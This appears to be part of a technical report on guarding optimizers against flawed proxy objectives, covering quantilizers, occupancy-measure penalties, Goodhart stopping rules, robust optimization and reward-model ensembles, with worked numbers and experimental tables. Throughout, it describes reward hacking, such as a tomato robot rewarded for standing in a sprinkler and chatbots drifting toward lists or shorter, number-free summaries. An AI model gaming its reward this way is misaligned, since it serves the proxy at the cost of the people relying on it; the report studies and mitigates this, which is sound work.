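Maximin over a list of objectives protects only against errors that someone put on the list. Designers who can't list the possible errors may still trust some way of behaving, such as what competent people usually do. If that behaviour rarely causes disasters, a system that never makes any action much more common than it is under that behaviour can't cause disasters often either, including ones nobody has imagined.

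### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based a decision rule on this idea. The quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), ranks the reference's actions by proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them, in proportion to how often the reference takes each one. At $q=1$ it imitates the reference. As $q$ approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the reference might take.

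Let $p(x)$ be the probability of action $x$ under the reference and $\pi(x)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction become $1/q$ times as likely, and the rest are ruled out, so $\pi(x)\le p(x)/q$ for every action. Let $c(x)\ge 0$ be any harm that the proxy fails to count. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_x\pi(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[c]}{q}$$

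The proof requires only that $c$ is never negative, so the designers don't need to know what the harm is.

Suppose human traders serve as the reference for a trading system, they crash the market on one day in a million, and each crash costs 10 billion dollars. The expected cost of their crashes is 10,000 dollars a day. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes a crash on at most one day in 10,000, at an expected cost of at most 1 million dollars a day. It reaches this limit if all the actions that cause crashes are among the top 1% by proxy score. A maximizer would cause a crash every day if that were the most profitable action.

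The quantilizer is also a maximin choice. Suppose that true value is $V=U-c$ and that the designers know only that the reference's expected cost is at most $C$. Whatever distribution $\pi$ the system uses, the worst possible $c$ puts all the cost on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor. The guaranteed value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-C\,\max_x\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}$$

For any limit on that factor, giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, and the others none, achieves the highest score. A quantilizer does this, so some quantilizer has the best guarantee.

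The right fraction depends on $C$. If the reference's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction $q$ averages $1-q/2$, and the guarantee is

$$1-\frac q2-\frac Cq$$

which is highest at $q=\sqrt{2C}$. With $C=0.02$, the best fraction is 0.2 and guarantees a value of 0.80, compared with 0.48 for the reference. At $q=0.01$ the guarantee would be −1.0. That fraction is right only if the reference's expected cost is as low as 0.00005. If $C$ is 0.5 or more, imitation is best. *When to use quantilization* likewise concludes that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than the average one.

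Best-of-n is simpler to run than a quantilizer and, according to a comment in *explained simply quantilizers*, almost as good. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can each make an action at most 100 times more common than it is in the trusted behaviour. The action chosen by best-of-100 averages the 99.0th percentile of proxy scores, and the quantilizer's averages the 99.5th.

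MIRI also considers systems that only have to reach a good enough score. Such a system might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach the score. A quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times as likely as the reference to build one, so it is unlikely to do so if the reference is very unlikely to.

### Small departures over many steps

The guarantee weakens quickly if a system quantilizes each of many choices separately. Suppose a trading system buys or sells once a minute, the reference does each with probability one half, and 60 purchases in a row would crash the market. If buying always scores higher, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ buys every time and crashes the market within an hour. Each purchase is only twice as likely as under the reference, but a run of 60 is $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, times as likely.

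In general, $T$ separate choices can make a sequence up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. To keep this factor at 100 over ten choices, each choice must come from the top 63% of actions, and over 100 choices from the top 95%. If the choices don't affect one another and their harms add up, the original limit of $1/q$ still applies to the total. But the crash in this example results from the purchases in combination.

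A system could avoid the problem by quantilizing over complete plans. At $q=0.5$, it would be at most twice as likely as the reference to crash the market, but it would have to rank plans for the whole hour instead of single trades.

Penalties in reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated insulin pump whose proxy objective counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to it action by action, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

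Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. Limiting how far this measure can shift prevents the policy from drifting into dangerous states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost any penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a minimum improvement. Penalties on occupancy measures and on action probabilities are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for a system that holds a long conversation or uses tools.

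### What a correlation guarantees

The quantilizer's limit on harm holds regardless of how good the proxy is. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy's scores have a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, which in this report's terms is net harm measured from the reference policy.

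To see what a correlation guarantees, rescale both rewards so that each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. We can then write the true reward as

$$V=rU+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;W$$

where $W$ is the part that the proxy doesn't capture. Under the reference, $W$ averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with $U$. Now let optimization raise the average proxy score to $a$, and let $w$ be the density ratio between the new occupancy measure and the reference's. Because $W$ averages 0 and is uncorrelated with $U$,

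$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]=\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1-aU)\,W]\;\ge\;-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1-aU)^2]}=-\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that also gave the chi-squared bound. The improvement in true reward is therefore at least

$$r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}$$

Liu and colleagues derived this expression as the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. An adversary can reach it by making $W$ lowest where the policy has increased its visits by more than the proxy score explains, so no one can prove a better guarantee from the correlation alone. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound, $\left(a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)/r$, is slightly weaker.

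For example, let $r=0.9$ and let the proxy score be normally distributed under the reference. Applying the Boltzmann formula until the score averages $a$ gives $\chi^2=e^{a^2}-1$. The last column assumes that the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, which makes the true gain exactly $ra$.

| Proxy gain $a$ | KL divergence (nats) | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case | True gain if jointly normal |
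|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.32 | −1.27 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −40 | −37 | 2.70 |

The guaranteed improvement peaks at a proxy gain of about 1 and disappears at about 1.65. An optimizer that maximizes the guarantee instead of the proxy score will therefore stop by itself at the peak. When the correlation is known, this formula gives a safe optimization strength, whereas Goldilocks' law showed only that some moderate strength can help.

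The formula also applies to quantilizers. With the same proxy, choosing from the top 20% raises the average score by 1.40 and guarantees an improvement of 0.64. That guarantee is higher than the Boltzmann formula can give at any strength, because the quantilizer doesn't give extra weight to the most extreme scores. Choosing from the top 1% raises the average score by 2.67, but the guaranteed improvement falls to −1.78.

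### Penalizing departures in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method called ORPO, which maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They tested it in five settings. Three were the traffic, COVID and blood sugar simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. In the fourth, a chatbot learned from a small reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot watered tomatoes, and its proxy gave extra points for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered.

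The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Reference | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
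| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, optimization did net harm in all five settings. In the blood sugar simulation, most of the benefit came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well as chi-squared, at −48.9. With the tomatoes the type of divergence mattered more, as KL on occupancy reached only 6.9. (KL penalties also have the theoretical weakness that heavy-tailed scores can defeat them.)

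These results overstate what designers could expect, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which designers usually can't do.

Liu and colleagues trained agents in the same five settings to maximize the exact worst case, a method they call Max-Min, and compared it with ORPO. Both methods need the density ratio, which they estimate with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference's. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's error in the traffic simulation stayed near 1.4, which is what pure guessing produces, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version of ORPO with more discriminator training.

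The next table shows the true reward and the worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation. The worst case is measured in standard deviations, with the reference at zero, and excludes behaviour that the reference never showed.

| Setting | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
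| COVID | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-Min had the better worst case in every setting, though only slightly with the tomatoes. ORPO with the better discriminator did best there, at −1.1. On the true reward, Max-Min beat ORPO in two settings and lost in three. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried combining several reward models, which raised the true reward only to 16.12.

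All the Max-Min policies have negative worst cases, so none is guaranteed to improve on the reference. Copying the reference gives $a=0$ and $\chi^2=0$, and so a worst case of zero. A perfect solution of the max-min problem would do at least as well. Training therefore fell short of the optimum that the theorem describes, perhaps because the discriminator's estimates were poor.

The results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values instead of measuring it, and reported the policy with the best worst case. The chosen correlation was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for blood sugar. Across nine values in each of four settings, only 13 of the 36 Max-Min policies earned more true reward than the reference. At $r=0.1$, which should be the most cautious value, the tomato robot scored 0.13, while the reference scored 5.96. Liu and colleagues attribute such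 failures to excessive caution, but caution would have led the robot to copy the reference.

### Behaviour the reference never shows

An exact optimizer would avoid states that the reference policy never visits, because visiting them makes the chi-squared divergence infinite. A trained optimizer may fail to detect these states. In the traffic simulation, the ORPO policy spent 0.04% of its time on behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Better discriminator training halved this share, and Max-Min eliminated it.

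The tomato robot's world is small enough for Liu and colleagues to count unfamiliar behaviour directly. It made up 0.025% of the ORPO policy's behaviour and 0.001% of the Max-Min policy's. Even these small shares matter, because the possible harm has no limit. If the worst unfamiliar action does harm of a million standard deviations, the worst case falls by about 250 standard deviations for ORPO and 10 for Max-Min. In the COVID and blood sugar simulations, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar behaviour, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare cases.

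Designers can make the adversary less extreme if they know more about the true reward. In another version of the method, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the adversary can change only their weights. This version guaranteed improvements of 0.20 standard deviations for traffic and 0.65 for COVID. It also achieved the best true reward of any method in the COVID simulation, −9.9.

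But the proxy for the COVID simulation left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the traffic proxy measured speed instead of commuting time. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so robustness to wrong weights again did not extend to features the proxy left out.

### Stopping when the path bends

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They represent each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space, with one coordinate for each combination of state and action. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function increases at a constant rate in one direction.

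An optimizer that starts inside the solid first moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, true reward rises too. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this turn can make true reward fall.

For example, suppose the proxy and true directions are 40 degrees apart and a face turns the path by 60 degrees. The proxy still rises, at half its original rate ($\cos 60° = 0.5$). If the path turns towards the true direction, it ends up 20 degrees from it, and true reward rises faster than before. If the path turns the other way, it ends up 100 degrees from the true direction, and true reward falls.

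Designers who know only that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$ have to allow for the bad turn. After a turn of $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction, the worst possible rate of change in true reward is proportional to $\cos(\varphi+\theta)$. This becomes negative once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

$$\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$$

The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below $\sin\theta$ times its initial rate. In the example, the gain after the turn is 0.5 times its initial rate, which is less than $\sin 40°=0.64$, so the optimizer stops at the face, even if the turn would have helped. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's rate of gain never increases along the steepest path. Each further turn is at least as risky as the last, so stopping under this rule gives the best worst case of any point on the path.

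The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly connected states, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward first rose and then fell. Since the rewards were random, this figure doesn't show how often proxies designed by people would fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the world's size and type.

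The rule depends on the assumed angle. If the designers in the example had assumed 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.34, and the optimizer would have continued along the face. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that an angle set too low can, in the worst case, allow as large a fall as having no rule. Setting it too high only makes the optimizer stop sooner.

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, but the two measures differ. Laidlaw and colleagues weight states by how often the reference policy visits them, while Karwowski and colleagues' angle gives no extra weight to familiar states. A limit on the angle therefore also covers unfamiliar behaviour, which makes it more useful but harder to establish by testing. Karwowski and colleagues' rule also starts from a policy that acts at random, which would be dangerous in a hospital or a power station, and it guarantees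 only that true reward won't fall below that policy's level.

### Whether designers can meet the conditions

A quantilizer multiplies the risk of its reference behaviour. To keep disasters below one in a million uses at $q=0.01$, the reference must cause them less than once in 100 million uses. To be 95% confident of this, designers would have to observe about 300 million uses of the reference without a disaster. If the reference is a network that imitates people, its own mistakes add to the risk, so those people's safety record doesn't establish the network's risk.

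The reference can also be safe on average even when its expected harm is high, if its benefits offset that harm. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose that half of the reference's actions are worth 100 and half are worth −100. Their average value is zero, but the top 1% by proxy score could all be bad. A quantilizer that samples from that 1% would then lose 100 every time, with no good actions to offset the harm.

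Correlation is easier to measure than the rate of disasters. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample with known true rewards and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If the correlation in a sample of 100 examples is 0.9, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. At a proxy gain of 1, using 0.85 instead of 0.9 reduces the guarantee in the normal example from 0.53 to 0.41.

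That interval assumes roughly normal data, however, and rare disasters violate the assumption. Suppose the proxy is perfect except for one outcome in 100,000, which is 100 standard deviations worse than its score indicates. The true correlation is 0.95, but a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing the flaw and showing a correlation of 1. The formula then imposes no penalty for departing from the reference, so an optimizer that relies on it will keep moving further away.

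Even when all the conditions hold, the limit on how much more likely an action can become also applies to good actions. If the reference would find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ will find it at most once in 10,000. A quantilizer will never find a solution that the reference would never find. Designers can broaden the reference, as Liu and colleagues did for the tomato robot by making 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement. But random actions include harmful ones that a careful reference would never take, and a quantilizer can make each of those up to $1/q$ times as likely.

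## What protection costs in performance

A quantilizer limits very good actions as well as disastrous ones, and other protective rules have similar drawbacks. The price of robustness is the true value a rule gives up when the original objective is right. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much true value the rule saves when the objective is wrong.

Suppose the investor whose payoff is $wm-w^2/(2s)$ has $s=1$ and believes that the return $m$ is 1, but the true return could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. An investor who trusts the estimate takes a position of 1. An investor who uses maximin assumes the worst case, a return of 0.7, and takes a position of 0.7. The table also includes two positions in between.

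| Position $w$ | Payoff if $m=1$ | Given up | Payoff if $m=0.7$ | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusts the estimate) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 (maximin) | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.045 |

Maximin lowers the payoff by 9% of the attainable amount if the estimate is right, and raises it by the same amount in the worst case. With a margin of error $e$, both differences equal $se^2/2$, so they grow in proportion to strength, like the other payoffs in this example.

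The first bit of caution gives much more protection relative to the performance lost than the last. Reducing the position from 1 to 0.9 lowers performance by 0.005 and prevents a loss of up to 0.025, while reducing it from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers performance by 0.025 and prevents a loss of at most 0.005.

Caution costs even more if the return is higher than the investor believed. At $m=1.3$, the trusting investor earns 0.800 and the maximin investor 0.665, a difference of 0.135. On average, taking a position of $1-c$ instead of 1 changes the payoff by

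$$c\,(1-\bar m)-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average true return. If the estimate is right on average, any caution lowers the average payoff. Caution raises it only if the estimate is too high by more than $c/2$ on average. Because of the optimizer's curse, this is often a reasonable thing to expect of an option that an optimizer has selected.

If the range of possible returns includes zero, the maximin choice is to take no position. With a range from −0.2 to 2.2, this avoids a possible loss of 0.7 but forgoes a payoff of 0.5 if the estimate is right. At $s=100$, the forgone payoff is 50.

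A rule that minimizes the worst regret avoids this inaction. For both ranges, it picks a position of 1, the same as the investor who trusts the estimate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a regret criterion to language model training and considers reward distributions that differ from the learned one. But low regret doesn't rule out net harm. At a return of −0.2, a position of 1 still loses 0.7.

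### Guarding against only some of the errors

When many estimates could be wrong, maximin assumes that they all go wrong together. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim let the designer choose how many errors to guard against. Suppose that a plan uses an amount $x_j$ of each of $n$ items, that each unit of item $j$ uses an estimated $a_j$ of some limited capacity $b$, and that this estimate could be too low by up to $d_j$. The plan must satisfy

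$$\sum_j a_jx_j+\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\;\sum_{j\in S}d_jx_j\;\le\;b$$

The second term is the most that any $\Gamma$ of the errors could add. Bertsimas and Sim call $\Gamma$ the budget of uncertainty. At $\Gamma=0$ the plan trusts every estimate, and at $\Gamma=n$ it guards against all the errors at once. (If $\Gamma$ isn't a whole number, one more estimate can be partly wrong.)

In one example, a planner chooses from 200 items to load the most valuable cargo weighing at most 4,000 in total. Each item's weight is estimated at between 20 and 29, and the estimate could be off by up to 10%.

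| Budget $\Gamma$ | Value of the cargo | Value given up | Limit on the chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.8 | 5,585 | 0.1% | 45% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.3% | 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

Giving up 1.5% of the value makes overloading unlikely, and giving up the remaining 4% protects against events that almost never happen. The limits on the chance of overloading assume that the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, so that they mostly cancel. The budget needed for a given level of safety then grows only with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of items. For the same 0.6% limit, a planner with 20,000 items would have to guard against about 360 errors, or 1.8% of the items, compared with 18% for 200 items.

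This protection gives up little performance, but it fails if the errors have a common cause. If a faulty scale gave low estimates, so that every item weighed 10% more than estimated, the cargo planned at $\Gamma=36.8$ would be about 7% over the limit.

### Combining several reward models

Reward models that share training data also tend to share errors, which limits what developers gain by combining them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of five reward models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a variance penalty, and compared the results. The models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, they treated the score from a much larger reward model as the true value. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preference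 labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the combined scores produced a final true value about 30% higher than single reward models did, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. True value never declined with the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the average when labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the end of a very intensive search, where a single proxy is most likely to have failed, so they don't show how much performance protection sacrifices when the proxy is right.

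In reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty, training on the ensemble's lowest score or with the variance penalty prevented the decline in true value without a noticeable loss of performance. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent the decline, and performance dropped significantly. The variance penalty mostly restricts the model where the reward models disagree, whereas a KL penalty restricts it everywhere. With noisy labels, training on the average score increased this disagreement about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%.

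Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into several reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with more diverse ensembles whose members didn't. In a summarization task, a larger reward model judged how often the best-of-n summary beat an unoptimized one:

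| Proxy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Taking the lowest score was worse overall than the other rules for combining scores, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. More pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarization task. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining models with different errors, and pessimism added little. Hahami and colleagues say the lowest-score rule does worse because it discards the information in every other score.

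The lowest score can also be meaningless unless developers put the reward models on a common scale. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. One model might therefore add 5 points to the score of every answer to a question, and taking the lowest score would exclude that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding to the training objective a term that pulls scores towards zero.

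No rule for combining scores helped with errors that all five reward models shared. After reinforcement learning against a diverse ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moved the outputs so far from the training data that all the reward models misjudged them in the same way. Developers who use an ensemble must run five models, but get no more protection against these errors than one would provide.

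Ensembles of reward models can require less computation if their members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three separate output layers and achieved a true reward similar to that of three full reward models. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, while each full model needed three. But sharing most of a network may make the ensemble less diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that varied only the output layer resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles that also adapted the network's inner layers.

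### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A penalty can also target answers that look unlike those the reward model handles well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score.

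The test used best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The prediction network was trained only on answers to grade-school math problems. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
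| Harder mathematics | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy even at the best number of samples, but the reward model was poor. On the harder mathematics and mixed reasoning problems, ignoring it and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much the penalty would reduce performance with an accurate reward model, which might correctly give its highest score to an unusual answer. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th out of 1,000.

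Yu and colleagues tested a cruder penalty that used the features of a random network instead of the reward model's internal features. When strong, this penalty lowered the best accuracy in grade-school mathematics from 78.9% to 78.1%, but raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.2% to 74.9%. A penalty of the same strength that used the reward model's own features raised the best accuracy to 82.1% and accuracy at 512 samples to 81.0%.

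Yu and colleagues argue that limits on how far the whole distribution can move are too conservative, because they penalize all unfamiliar answers alike, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. They cite Huang and colleagues' method, which uses a chi-squared penalty. It stopped accuracy from falling as the number of samples grew, but seldom beat ordinary best-of-n with the ideal number of samples. But developers can find that number only if they can check the answers. When they can't, a method that doesn't depend on it may be worth some lost accuracy.

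### Costs that better training can remove

Part of the price in practice comes from inefficient training. In robust reinforcement learning, which trains an agent for the worst reward function in a set, many of the functions are equivalent. Suppose that each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an additional

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the one at the start. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

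Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep only one reward function from each group of equivalent ones. In a small example, this reduces the number of reward functions an adversary has to try from about 16,000 to 20. They prove that removing the duplicates does not change the best worst-case value, so any improvement comes from easier training, not weaker protection.

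The table compares the paper's method with standard robust training on four simulated walking or running robots. In the last two columns, random changes to the training reward could mean that robots were rewarded for moving backward. All scores use the original reward.

| Robot | Standard, correct reward | New method, correct reward | Standard, altered reward | New method, altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
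| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 1,187 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | −260 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | −314 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 379 | 446 |

The new method did better with both the correct and the altered reward, although two of the robots still failed badly when the reward was altered. Over eight tasks with the correct reward, average scores rose by 17.6% with this version of the method and by 39.0% with a version that uses a KL penalty. Training took roughly 10% to 25% longer. Both methods compared are robust, so the results show that standard robust training lowers performance more than it needs to, but not how much performance an agent loses by being robust at all.

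### Is caution cheap insurance?

The evidence that protection reduces performance only slightly is strongest when the protection is mild or well targeted. The cargo planner's performance fell by 1.5%, and Coste and colleagues found no noticeable loss from an ensemble with a small KL penalty. Broader protection can reduce performance more. The Max-Min agents earned less true reward than the ORPO agents in three of five settings.

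Critics can also argue that competition discourages caution, because a system that doesn't fully maximize its proxy will usually score lower on that proxy. The trusting investor forecasts 0.5 and the maximin investor 0.455, whatever the true return is, so a client who compares the forecasts will see that the maximin investor's is 9% lower but won't see the benefit of caution. If clients switch to the trusting investor, the maximin investor loses their business and its caution no longer protects them.

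This is more a reason for moderate caution than for no caution. A position of 0.9 looks only 1% worse than a position of 1, and it provides more than half of maximin's protection. The argument is also weaker when clients can observe true value. Someone who checked answers to mathematics problems would prefer Yu and colleagues' cautious system, because it gets more of them right. Rare disasters are harder to check for, since a client may compare two systems for years before either one fails. The experiments above tested systems in isolation, so we can't tell from them whether users would abandon the cautious ones.

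Tighter limits during one stage of training may also increase reward hacking in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a language model with 14 billion parameters first learned from a fixed set of preferences, under tighter or looser limits on how far it could move from its reference behaviour. It then continued training with new feedback. Models trained under tighter limits hacked the reward more, the opposite of what theory predicted. Hacking increased consistently with tightness across the strengths tested, which establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The experiment used only one language model and one set of mathematics problems, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

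### When doing nothing causes harm

The investor can always avoid losses by staying out of the market, but in other cases inaction harms people. Suppose a disease kills 30 of every 100 untreated patients, and doctors expect a new drug to reduce this to 20, with a plausible range of 10 to 35. Under maximin, they would withhold the drug because 35 deaths are worse than 30. Withholding it leads to 10 more deaths per 100 patients if the doctors' estimate is right, and 5 fewer in the worst case.

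The result depends on treating the consequences of inaction as certain. If the disease could kill anywhere from 20 to 40 untreated patients, maximin recommends the drug, because at worst 35 patients die with it and 40 without it. Designers who measure every plan against the present state should therefore ask what will happen if the system does nothing. An unstable aircraft like the X-29, for example, would be lost within seconds if its controller did nothing.

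Language models can also do harm by leaving things out. The summaries that omitted numbers were less likely to contain a factual error, but less useful to a reader who needed the numbers.

### Improving the objective instead

Designers can put the same effort into making the proxy more accurate. If the investor does more research and narrows the range of possible returns to between 0.85 and 1.15, the guaranteed payoff under maximin rises from 0.245 to 0.361, and the payoff given up if the estimate is right falls from 0.045 to 0.011. Better information improves both the worst case and the expected one, while caution improves the worst case at the expense of the expected one.

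More data also helps a stronger optimizer more. If the margin of error $e$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations, the performance lost to protection, $se^2/2$, is proportional to $s/N$. An investor who becomes ten times stronger needs ten times as much data to keep that loss at the same absolute level.

Ensembles and better reward models can work together. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger or trained on more data. But better reward models also have limits. Yu and colleagues point out that developers can collect examples of good answers fairly easily, but can't list every way to exploit a reward model.

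The kind of data designers add also matters. In the chatbot's preference data, lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, yet the reward models came to favour lists. More comparisons of the same kind might not correct this. Designers would probably learn more by asking people to judge the list-filled answers that the optimizer produced, and by doing the same whenever further training leads to a new habit.
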